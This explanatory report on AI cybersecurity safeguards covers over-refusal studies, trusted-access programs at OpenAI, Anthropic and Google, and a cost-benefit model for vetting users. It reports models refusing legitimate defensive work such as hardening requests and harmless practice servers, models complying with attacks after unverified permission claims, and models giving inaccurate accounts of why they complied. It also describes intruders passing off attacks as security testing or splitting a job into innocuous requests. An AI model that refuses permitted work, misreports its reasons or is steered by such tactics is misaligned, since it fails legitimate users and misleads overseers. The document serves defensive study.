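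The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests. Claude refused most often, at 19.5 percent, and Llama least, at 6.6 percent. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained one of eleven attack words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent of the rest. They refused none of the requests about analyzing logs, 34.3 percent of those about malware, and 43.8 percent of those about hardening, which means tightening a system's settings to make it harder to attack.

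The models refused 21.8 percent of the requests that included a statement of authorization, compared with 11.6 percent of those that did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such statements with attempts to trick them.

These rates come from a crude count, in which software marked an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list. The list includes "I can't help" but also "potentially malicious", so a helpful answer that called a suspicious file potentially malicious would count as a refusal. When three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they judged 35 percent to be refusals, while the software had marked 50 percent. Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their rates as upper bounds, and they think the overall pattern still holds. But the software may have overcounted refusals more for malware requests, because answers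 about malware are more likely to contain the word "malicious". That would inflate one of the highest rates in the study.

A request also counted as stating authorization if it contained certain keywords. These included "authorized" and "blue team", a common name for defenders, but also "our network" and "competition". Some students whose requests counted may have only mentioned whose network it was.

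Most of the comparisons are between different requests. A student who asks about an exploit usually wants something riskier than one who asks about a log file, so the gap between 30.5 and 11.2 percent reflects the tasks as well as the wording. People may also be more likely to say they have permission when they expect their request to look bad.

Only one test held the task roughly constant. The researchers had requests reworded to remove the statement of authorization but keep the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. This is the study's best evidence that the statement itself made the models more likely to refuse, but it is weak. The published rates imply that only about 130 requests contained such a statement, so the drop amounts to about ten refusals. The paper describes rewording prompts that the models had refused, and reports no second run of the unchanged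 prompts. Models often respond differently to the same prompt when it is repeated, so some of those refusals might have disappeared without rewording. In the one example the paper prints, the rewording changed more than the words about authorization.

The study's most striking figure is a 50 percent refusal rate for requests that contained both attack words and a statement of authorization. This is even weaker evidence, because by the same calculation there were only about ten such requests.

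Campbell and colleagues also tested whether a simple program could predict the refusals. Using only the attack words and statements of authorization, the program ranked a refused request above an answered one 57 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Using a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning, it did so 83 percent of the time. The models were therefore responding to what a request was about, and individual attack words were only a small part of that.

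All three models date from 2024. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the month before the study appeared.

### What a claim of permission is worth

Newer models seem to react to claims of permission in the opposite way. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, tested eight of them as AI agents, which take actions with tools instead of only answering questions. They found that unverified claims in a prompt could make the models much more willing to help with attacks. When the researchers asked the models afterwards why they had complied, the models gave such claims among their most common reasons.

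A model's account of its own reasons is not always accurate. On the hardest tasks, 69 percent of the explanations cited a defensive purpose that nobody had stated. When asked the follow-up question, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes apologized and asked for documents proving authorization. Jones and colleagues point out that a user could easily forge such documents.

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the intruders exploited this weakness by passing off their attacks as legitimate security testing.

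A claim of permission is evidence of permission only if authorized users make it more often than intruders do. In the student contest, about 6 percent of requests contained what the researchers counted as such a claim. If other defenders behave like the students, and intruders make the claim in more than 6 percent of their requests, the claim is a sign of intrusion and the older models were right to become more suspicious. The study cannot show whether this is true, because it includes no requests from intruders.

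The value of a claim of authorization also depends on how models respond to it. Suppose authorized testers mention their permission in half of their requests, and intruders claim permission in a quarter of theirs. The claim then halves the odds that a requester is an intruder. If models start to help more readily when they see the claim, every intruder has a reason to make it. Once all intruders do, and testers haven't changed their behavior, the claim doubles the odds of intrusion. Testers could also start stating their permission every time, but then the claim would no longer distinguish them from intruders.

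An admission of bad intent is much better evidence, because hardly anyone with permission would make one. But models that refuse after an admission will catch only careless intruders, since others can leave out their purpose.

A more detailed claim, with a client's name and contract dates, takes only slightly more effort to invent. It becomes useful when somebody can check the details, because the check provides the evidence.

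### Company rules for unverified claims

Some AI companies publish policies on how their models should treat a user's stated purpose. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a model should treat good and bad purposes differently. If a user indicates an illicit purpose, the model should refuse, even if it would have given the same information in another context. For example, it should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb one meter in radius for someone who simply asks, but not for someone who says they are building the bomb and want to buy enough explosives.

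Refusing to give a bomb builder the formula for a sphere does little to prevent harm, because the formula is in any geometry book. OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. Such a refusal depends on what the user has said, and it would make sense even if the answer were useless to an attacker.

When the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids answering, the model should usually comply. OpenAI also tells it never to ask about the user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking would achieve little, because a user with bad intentions could give an acceptable answer.

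For information with both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts without detailed step-by-step instructions. The rules for restricted content have no "good cause" exception, even for research that seems legitimate, so a penetration tester's statement of permission should make little difference where these rules apply. Someone who asks for an ordinary backup script should not need to state that they have permission.

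OpenAI explains the problem with unverified claims most directly in an example about politics. A user gives his age and family situation and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should offer general arguments but not tailor them to him. OpenAI explains in a note beside the example that people could otherwise get around the ban on targeted persuasion by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

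Elsewhere the Model Spec comes close to stating the third premise. It says that many violations of OpenAI's usage policies are hard to prevent through the model's behavior, because they concern what people do with an answer after they have it. OpenAI relies mainly on measures outside the model to deal with these violations. It has updated the document twice since October 2025, in December 2025 and August 2026, and its published summaries mention no change to the rules on illicit or dual-use requests. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

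Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its models, lists limited knowledge of the context in which a model is deployed among the causes of unsafe or unhelpful behavior. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi includes how to treat claims of authority among the questions that still need answers.

### Judging the content

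If users can lie about their purpose, a model could ignore the stated purpose and judge only what it would be helping to do. Linder and colleagues propose this, and their framework is the strongest alternative to the view that safeguards must verify authorization. They accept that a request does not reliably reveal whether a user means well, and instead weigh the harm a single answer could do against the benefit of such answers to all legitimate users.

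Most of the researchers work at Irregular, an AI security company. They had cybersecurity experts write requests that ranged from harmless to plainly malicious and rate each one while ignoring its stated purpose. The experts then looked for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment, and changed the rating scheme to separate them. They repeated this until they found no more obvious pairs, and the final scheme had the framework's five properties.

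To judge how dangerous an answer is, a reviewer lists the attacks it could plausibly support. For each attack, the reviewer estimates how much the answer would raise the chance of success and how much harm the attack would do. The first estimate depends on how much of the work the answer completes and how much expertise the attacker would otherwise need. The reviewer can then average the results across the attacks or use the highest.

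The reviewer judges the benefit across all the legitimate users who might send the request, not only the person who sent it. Linder and colleagues justify treating harm and benefit differently on the grounds that a small share of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage, while the benefits of helping defenders are spread over many people.

Their comparison of two requests for help making software start automatically shows how the ratings can separate requests that use the same technique:

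| Property | Start at login on Windows | Start at boot on a Cisco Meraki device |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an attack the answer completes | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Harm the attack could do | Low | Medium |
| Expertise the answer shows | One to three years' experience | Ten years or more |
| Benefit to defenders | Negligible | Negligible |
| Frequency among legitimate users | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

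If a policy banned the shared technique, the model would refuse both requests. Under a policy based on these ratings, it could answer the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one without any information about the user. The administrator of a company's Cisco devices would then not get the model's help, but few people are in that position.

The framework also exposes decisions that depend too much on stated purpose. In one example, the user supplies login details for a company's cloud storage and asks the model to copy all files whose names suggest they contain passwords and to delete the previous day's activity logs. Three leading models refused when the request began with an openly malicious statement, but complied with a version that asked for the same actions without it. The experts rated the request medium risk and thought legitimate users would rarely send it. The models should have treated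 it as suspicious even without a stated purpose, because it involved collecting passwords and deleting logs, both of which Volt Typhoon did.

But a policy that ignores stated purpose altogether also ignores admissions of a bad purpose. A better policy would consider a stated purpose only when it counts against the request. OpenAI's rules partly do this, since they let a bad purpose count against a request but don't allow restricted content because of a good one.

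The framework is less suited to ordinary administration, because it weighs attack against defense and much of an administrator's work is neither. The strictest of the sample policies allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit to defenders. It would refuse the Windows request, because the experts rated its benefit to defenders as negligible. Read literally, it would even refuse to convert a folder of image files from one format to another, which is one of the paper's examples of negligible benefit. Linder and colleagues say this policy would be too restrictive. They offer looser ones that also consider how often legitimate users make a request, the property that most protects administrators.

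In another example, an administrator asks for a service account for automated maintenance that has full access and skips the second login check. The experts rated the risk as low, although they noted that the account could turn limited access into more lasting access. The new account in the five-step session would probably get a similar rating, whether the administrator or the stranger asked for it.

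The experts sometimes disagreed about the ratings, such as whether extracting data from a Windows account database takes one to three years of experience or more than three. They found it particularly hard to estimate how often legitimate users make a given request, because they had worked at companies with different technologies and policies. The paper describes the Windows request as meaningfully relevant to defense in its discussion but rates that benefit as negligible in its table. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, which summarizes the work, describes the framework as a synthesis of expert judgment and not an objective measurement. The researchers have not tested whether models that follow the framework refuse fewer defenders or help fewer attackers.

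An attacker can also divide a job into requests that each look harmless. The intruders in the November 2025 campaign did this, and Linder and colleagues concede that a framework that rates requests individually could miss such an attack. They call for additional controls that consider a user's requests together. Those controls might reveal the attack, but a long penetration test could produce much the same series of requests.

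If an intruder and an authorized tester ask for the same exploit, a policy based only on the content of requests must treat them alike. It will either help the intruder or refuse the tester, and its designers can only choose which mistake does less harm. More precise ratings would not solve this problem, but reliable information about the users might.

### Judging the environment

An AI agent can often examine the system it has been asked to attack, and Jones and colleagues propose that it do so before deciding whether to help. The agent would look at the target's pages, server responses and security certificate to work out what kind of system the target is, then consider this evidence together with what the user had said. A model that only writes a script in a chat window usually can't examine the target.

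The proposal sorts targets into three classes. Red targets are in government, health care, the power grid or transportation, and the agent should always refuse to help attack them. Green targets are plainly fake, such as practice servers, and the agent should always help. Everything else is yellow, and whether the agent should help depends on the context. Jones and colleagues expect most security work to fall into this class.

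Eight AI models were tested on flaws in websites. In the easiest tasks, the targets were bare practice servers that anyone looking at them could tell were not working sites. When such a server appeared under a real organization's address, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every time, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13 percent of the time. The models that always refused were relying on the address, although the page showed that the target was harmless.

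The next set of tasks was more realistic. The agents saw the real website of an organization in one of the red classes, along with a vulnerable page that the researchers had added through their own server. Under the proposed rules, an agent should have examined the site, recognized what it was and refused. Each of the eight models attempted twenty tasks five times, for a total of 800 runs. Only 18 runs had the outcome Jones and colleagues wanted.

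Six of the models refused 5 percent or fewer of these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had refused every harmless server in the easy tasks, refused none of the realistic ones. The two sets of tasks differed in more than their pages. The models often cited unverified claims of authorization when explaining why they had gone ahead, so the test does not show how much of the change was due to the environment and how much to the claims.

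The figure of 18 understates how often the models refused. GPT-5.2 refused 62 percent of the realistic tasks, but it examined the site before refusing in only 13 runs. Its other refusals would have protected the organizations just as well, but they don't count because the test measures whether a model refuses for the right reason. A model that refuses without examining the site will also turn away people with harmless practice servers.

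Most of the models could recognize a live website when asked. In a separate check, the researchers cut off the record of a run just after the agent first opened the site and asked the model whether it was looking at a live system or a test. On the hardest tasks, which used unmodified websites, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly identified a live system 95 percent of the time, yet it had refused none of those tasks. The tasks asked only for an investigation and a plan for testing the site, not an attack, so going ahead was less serious than in the realistic tasks. Still, the models had useful evidence about the target and mostly did not act on it.

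These results cover only web flaws, and Jones and colleagues note that the most sensitive targets are internal systems they could not test. The study includes nothing like the five-step session, where someone with a valid password uses ordinary commands inside a company's network. The researchers also ran every model in agent software made by OpenAI, which may not have suited the other companies' models as well. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

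Examining the target is most useful when it makes permission easy to infer. If a practice server really is on the user's own computer, the user is probably entitled to attack it, and even if they aren't, the attack could harm hardly anyone else. Examining the target can also catch honest mistakes, such as a mistyped address.

For a live system, the environment reveals much less about permission. A certificate may show that a website belongs to a hospital, but not whether the hospital has hired someone to test it. Penetration testers often work on live systems because those are the ones their clients need to protect. The red class applies regardless of permission, so a hospital's own security team would get no help with testing the hospital's website. Refusing some fully authorized people may be justified where a mistake could kill someone. In the yellow class, which covers most of the work,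 the agent still has to establish permission some other way.

A model may also mistake a live system for a practice server, and an intruder has reason to encourage that error. Jones and colleagues want agents to base their decisions on facts they have verified, but the user may control some of what an agent observes.

If the administrator and the stranger both ask an agent to carry out the five-step session, both can claim that the finance department wants a backup, so the claim is weak evidence. The content of the request is better evidence because it shows that the task is common but would also be useful to an intruder. The environment shows that the server is live and that the account has the necessary rights. But neither the content nor the environment distinguishes the administrator from the stranger, who is logged in with the administrator's password. To tell them apart, the agent would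 need something the stranger could not supply, such as confirmation from the finance department.

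## How trusted-access programs verify users

AI companies have begun to vet some users outside the conversation and relax some safeguards for those who pass. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run such a *trusted-access program* for cybersecurity work. The companies check who the user is and whether security work is plausibly the user's job, but seldom whether the owner of a particular system has agreed to a particular test.

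### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program as a pilot in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) comes close to stating the argument's third premise. It gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could help someone either repair the code or attack it.

In April OpenAI began expanding its trusted-access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names Bank of America, Cisco and the security company CrowdStrike among the first organizations to join. The members OpenAI had vetted most closely could also use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse security work less often. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying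 who gets access. OpenAI reasoned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user, the evidence that the user can be trusted and the level of access, as well as on the model.

Since August the program has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red is for authorized security assessments and vulnerability research, and only organizations can apply for it. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized security model, requires separate approval in addition to Red.

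Individuals who want Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check run by Persona, a verification company. The check includes a government ID and signals such as the health of the user's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individuals also need a hardware security key, a small physical device that they plug in or tap when logging in. A login credential saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide.

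The ID check connects a real person to the account, and the key protects the account afterwards. The stranger in the five-step session has the administrator's password, but even if the administrator had a Daybreak account with the same password, the stranger could not log in to it without the key.

Organizations complete a business verification, also with Persona, and then a review by OpenAI. After approval, administrators must still turn Daybreak on for chosen users, or for chosen projects if the company's own software sends requests to the model, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. People who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through ChatGPT must then also turn it on themselves before making a request. If they leave it off, they get the standard refusals.

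Organizations with Red must also have staff log in through a single company-controlled sign-on. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts software requests only from network addresses on an agreed list. The list limits where requests come from but not which computers the user may attack.

### The same prompt from different accounts

In May 2026, OpenAI's trusted-access program had three levels. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, vetted members could use the same model with looser safeguards, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) demonstrates how access changes an answer by comparing responses to two linked prompts, the first at the lower two levels and the second at the upper two.

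In the first prompt, a user requests a working exploit for a published flaw in a popular web framework, with documentation. At the standard access level, either a filter flags the chat or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to test it on.

The second prompt is a request to test the exploit on a named live website by running a command that identifies the operating system. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program to attack the site, tries it on the practice server and reports that it got in.

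Neither prompt mentions permission, a client or a contract. Each prompt is worded identically at both access levels, so the difference in the answers comes from the account's level of access. The same model answers the first prompt at both levels, but a separately trained model answers the second at the higher level. OpenAI chose the examples and does not report how often each answer occurred, so they illustrate the design but do not measure how reliably it works.

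The second prompt names a target, but GPT-5.5-Cyber's published answer includes no question about who owns it. A real user at that access level would already have passed a stricter check, but that check would have covered the user and the general kind of work.

OpenAI now gives new business members almost the same exploit request to test their setup. If the model refuses, OpenAI tells them to first check whether they signed in with the right identity and are using the right organization and project. It adds that a refusal can also mean the request has hit a policy limit.

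OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed test requests for advanced attack work, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with standard safeguards and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, completed 95.0 percent.

Blue made so little difference because it removes only the separate filters, and GPT-5.6 Sol's training still leads it to refuse such requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber was trained differently, so for the most dangerous requests, vetting matters mainly because it gives the user a different model. The tests varied the model and the level of access, not the person asking, so an intruder who got hold of a working Red account would presumably see much the same rate.

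### Anthropic's three tiers

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. It described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. At first only members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that secure critical software, could use Mythos 5. Since October the company's vetting scheme for security professionals has also covered newer Mythos models, along with the Opus and Sonnet models.

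Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals, including independent researchers and bug bounty participants, can apply for it. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit development, and is open only to organizations, with up to 75 approved users each. Specialized Access covers authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight operating systems, for up to 25 users.

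An administrator who only wants a backup script should not need any of these, since the program is for people whose security work the ordinary safeguards block. Some get access anyway, because Defense Access on Anthropic's Team plan applies to every user in the organization, which at a small company would include the bookkeeper.

Individuals applying for Defense Access show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describe their security work. Organizations supply their legal name, address and registration number, and attest to security controls such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. From December 15, that second proof must be one that a fake login page cannot capture.

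Red Team Access requires more evidence about what the applicant does. A company's in-house team must show that its employer runs a serious security program, for example with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least twelve months. The team must identify itself and its leader and give some evidence of its skill, such as members' testing certifications or a redacted report from an earlier test. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance.

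An established testing firm can qualify with one proof of its standing, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit in the CVE list for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services and two certified testers. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.

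In-house and government teams must confirm advance authorization, but the lists for testing firms don't include this requirement. This is odd, because testing firms are the applicants whose normal business is attacking other people's systems. A smaller firm's redacted contract shows only that a client once authorized a test.

Anthropic's approval at any tier covers only the organization's own code, products and infrastructure, plus bug bounties and similar research that it does independently. To work for customers, the organization needs a separate approval for each service. It must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and name a company officer who signs off. The listed requirements do not include each client's written consent.

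Customers of such a service receive finished work, such as a report that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never prompt the model themselves. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that malicious users have much less room to steer a model toward an attack when they can receive only a patch or a security alert than when they have direct access. Limiting the output reduces the risk, so Anthropic needs to know less about the person who receives it.

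Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, though some organizations have exemptions. A reviewer can then read a user's requests together, but cannot tell from them whether the target's owner has agreed.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test the relevant type of system and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. The authorization requirement is closer to a check on permission than anything in the lower tiers, but authority to test power grids in general is different from the consent of the company that runs a particular grid. Organizations already in Project Glasswing moved into this tier without a new approval for the models that were current at the time.

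Eligibility also depends on factors that have little to do with permission. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed the risk that a government could compel an organization to hand over its access. It also said Anthropic would be more cautious toward organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, who might pass on or repurpose the capabilities. Such an organization could fail the review even if it had the owner's consent for every test it runs.

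### What the companies check

Google launched a similar program in September 2026 for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports more than 650 partners. Partners get early access to a Gemini model specialized in finding and repairing flaws. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organization's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their own security, incident response and penetration testing teams, and must track how those employees use the model. Like the other two companies, Google permits authorized attack simulations but mostly checks the organization.

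The table compares what OpenAI and Anthropic ask for.

| Fact | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government ID or business verification | Government ID or business verification |
| Occupation | Review of the applicant's stated work and capabilities | Description of the work, plus outside evidence for Red Team Access |
| Account security | Hardware key for individuals, single sign-on for Red | The organization's attestation, plus some settings that Anthropic enforces |
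| Control of a cloud account | Not a listed requirement | A command or a special role created inside the account |
| Permission for the particular target | A promise in the contract | Confirmation of advance authorization from in-house and government red teams |

The evidence is strongest for identity and weakest for permission, and even a passed check can establish less than it seems to. For example, customers who use Claude through a cloud provider prove that they control their cloud account by running a command that only its administrator could run, but the computers they plan to attack may be outside that account.

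Employers also do part of the checking. For Red Team Access, an organization attests that it does background checks and controls the devices its testers use. Anthropic limits access to the team named in the application but relies on the organization to add the right people and remove them when they leave.

Neither program lists a letter of authorization for each job among its requirements. OpenAI's contract for organizations instead has the applicant guarantee that its application is true and agree to use the program only for legitimate, defensive and authorized work. If a breach leads to a claim by someone else, the applicant must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual caps on its liability do not apply.

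Such a promise is more trustworthy than a sentence in a prompt because OpenAI knows who made it and can hold them to it. A registered company with assets has good reason not to lie. But the promise offers little protection against an intruder using someone else's account, or against an honest mistake. For example, before the Iowa courthouse test, Coalfire could have confirmed in good faith that someone with authority had approved the work.

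OpenAI's policy also defines abuse more broadly than the CFAA defines unauthorized access. It forbids compromising a system "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". An administrator who used Daybreak to copy the finance folder and sell it would break this rule, though perhaps not the CFAA's ban on exceeding authorized access. However, OpenAI's identity checks would not detect malicious intent in an employee with a clean record.

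In its May announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorized. Some security tools already partially check these things.

### Proof of control over a target

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells AWS Security Agent, a tool that can run penetration tests. Before a test, AWS requires the customer to prove it owns each website domain the tool will attack. The customer can do this by adding a code to the domain's records in DNS, the internet's address book, or by placing the code at a set location on the web server. If the customer manages the domain's DNS in the same AWS account, it can have the tool add the record with one click.

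Either method catches a mistyped address, but the DNS method is harder for an intruder to get past. Someone who has taken over a web server often cannot edit the domain's DNS record, which is usually kept elsewhere.

Control of a domain still does not prove permission to test it. Snyk's *Verify domain ownership*, the manual page for another security-testing product, treats the check as proof that the customer owns the domain and has authorization to test it. But a web developer may be able to edit the company's DNS record without having the authority to order a security test of its website.

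Subdomains raise the problem of split control again. Once a customer has verified example.com by either method, AWS also allows tests of its subdomains, such as billing.example.com. If an outside payment company runs the billing site, the customer controls the name but not the computers behind it, and the payment company may not have agreed to a test.

For systems on a private network, AWS offers a weaker check, which confirms that the domain name resolves to an address reserved for private use. Many organizations use the same private addresses, so the address alone does not show who owns the system. The finance server in the five-step session would probably have such an address whether the administrator or the stranger asked for the test.

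Domain validation suits a tool that carries out the attack itself, because the tool can be built not to start until the check succeeds. An AI company could apply the same rule to OpenAI's second demonstration prompt, which names a website. But the first prompt asks only for exploit code, which the user could then aim at any vulnerable server, including one they never mentioned to the model. For requests like this, the company has to rely on what it knows about the user or limit what the model will write.

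### Limits that apply to vetted users

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep some limits on technique and harm for the people they have vetted. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that others cannot use it
- physical-world damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

Only the last of these depends on what the user says about their purpose. A ban on extortion hardly affects legitimate users. The ban on denial-of-service attacks affects them more, because a company might want to know how much traffic its website can handle and could agree in writing to a test. Anthropic's ban has no exception for such tests.

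OpenAI's limits vary more by tier. In May it said its safeguards would still block trusted-access users from credential theft, stealth, persistence, deploying malware and exploiting third-party systems. A penetration tester might need to do several of these things with the owner's full agreement. By August, Red users could get some help of this kind. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user asks for a Mac tool that decrypts a web browser's stored cookies, which can contain the data that keeps a person logged in to websites. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without Blue access, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered.

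However, Red does not remove every safeguard. OpenAI warns that a system may still block requests that seem high-risk or too ambiguous, and that a model may still decline by itself. OpenAI's contract lists lateral movement and data theft as forms of cyber abuse, but allows authorized testing that does not enable real-world harm or target live systems without permission. Agencies in the government version of the program may not use it for offensive operations.

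The programs therefore use verified context to decide how far to relax limits on technique and harm, but some of those limits stay in place for every user. With Specialized Access and a power grid operator's written consent, a tester can have Claude help find out whether an attacker could reach the grid's controls, but cannot have Claude damage the equipment to prove that an attacker could.

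## Whether AI safeguards must rely on verified context

The argument's conclusion that safeguards must rely on verified context cannot hold for every request. An AI company can safely help with some requests without knowing anything about its users, and should refuse others even from users it has vetted thoroughly. A short calculation shows which requests the conclusion fits best.

### When helping does more good than harm

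Suppose that many people send a model the same request, and that a share *p* of them are ill-intentioned. Each honest user who gets help gains a benefit *B*. Each hostile user could do harm *H*, but could have done part of it without the model, so only the share *u* that the model's help adds counts against helping. The average result of helping, per request, is

(1 − p) × B − p × u × H

Refusing produces neither the benefit nor the added harm, so its result is zero. Helping is better when the expression above is positive, which is the same as

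p < B / (B + uH)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the largest share of hostile users at which helping is still worthwhile. The table applies it to the general public, where 3 percent of users are hostile, and to a vetted group, where 0.2 percent are. All the numbers are illustrative, and B is 1 throughout.

| Harm the model adds (uH) | Threshold | Open public (p = 3%) | Vetted group (p = 0.2%) |
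|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | Help | Help |
| 99 | 1% | Refuse | Help |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | Refuse | Refuse |

In the middle row, a thousand requests from the public would bring 970 units of benefit and 2,970 of harm, while a thousand from the vetted group would bring 998 of benefit and 198 of harm.

Verification changes p, while the technique largely determines u and H. For these two groups, vetting changes the decision only if uH is between about 32 and 499 times B. Below that range, where a nightly backup script surely falls, the company should help everyone. Above it, the company should refuse even the vetted group, as the trusted-access programs do with their universal bans. Helping would still be justified in the bottom row if a much stricter check, such as confirming the target owner's consent, cut p to 0.005 percent.

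The rule counts people with ill intent, whether or not they have permission. An employee authorized to open the finance folder counts toward p if they plan to sell it, while an uninvited researcher who means to report a flaw does not. Checking authorization therefore lowers p only to the extent that permission correlates with good intent.

Nobody has published a measured value of p for any of these programs, and its value can change, since better access gives intruders more reason to apply. Linder and colleagues' content ratings estimate parts of u, H and B. They suggest adding a rating for how often illegitimate users send a request, and they think the ratio of attackers' use to defenders' use may matter more than defenders' use alone.

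### Access that reaches the wrong people

Vetting lowers p only if the people who passed are the people using the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg reporting that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was by using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor.

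The group had reportedly used the model ever since, though not for attacks, and still had access when the story came out. Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group got in through a contractor's systems, so more careful vetting of the 40 chosen companies would not have stopped it.

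David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was bound to happen, because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. A leak to a chat group is weak evidence for his other conclusion, that China must already have breached the model.

Intruders can also use models that belong to someone else. Markovic (2026) reported in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed AI models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. These attackers stole ordinary model access, not vetted accounts, but the case shows that intruders find other people's access worth stealing.

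A program can tolerate some leakage. If people with stolen or shared accounts sent an extra 0.5 percent of the vetted group's requests in the worked example, p would rise to about 0.7 percent, still below the 1 percent threshold. For a more dangerous answer, with uH at 400, the threshold would be about 0.25 percent, so the program could tolerate such accounts sending only about one request in 2,000. Hardware keys and short user lists therefore matter most for the most dangerous models.

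Insiders pass identity checks, but they also tend to need less help. Michael Thomas already had the access and skill to delete ClickMotive's backups, so a model would have added little to the harm. A model would be much more useful to an insider who wanted to attack other companies through the employer's vetted account.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published how often vetted users misuse their models, so outsiders cannot tell whether a program's p is closer to 0.2 percent or 2 percent.

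Verification can go wrong. In its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI says that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Daybreak Blue users. It apologized and asked them to reapply, but did not promise to approve them. OpenAI did not say how many users lost access, or whether the fault had let in people who should have failed verification.

Wrongly admitting a hostile user raises p, and wrongly rejecting an honest one loses B. If vetting rejected one honest applicant in five, the company would still deliver four-fifths of the benefit, while refusing everyone would deliver none. So mistaken rejections are a reason to offer appeals and second attempts, but they don't make a blanket refusal better than vetting.

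### Cobalt Strike

Security companies were selling dangerous tools to vetted buyers long before AI companies did. Cobalt Strike, which the security engineer Raphael Mudge released in 2012, lets penetration testers control the computers they have broken into, much as an intruder would. Its current owner, Fortra, vets buyers before selling them a license.

Criminals got hold of Cobalt Strike anyway, mostly through cracked copies with the license check removed. The security company Proofpoint saw attackers' use of the tool rise by 161 percent from 2019 to 2020. The Conti ransomware group tried to get a real license. According to KrebsOnSecurity's reading of the group's leaked chats, Conti put about $60,000 toward it, half for the license and half for a legitimate company that would buy it for the group.

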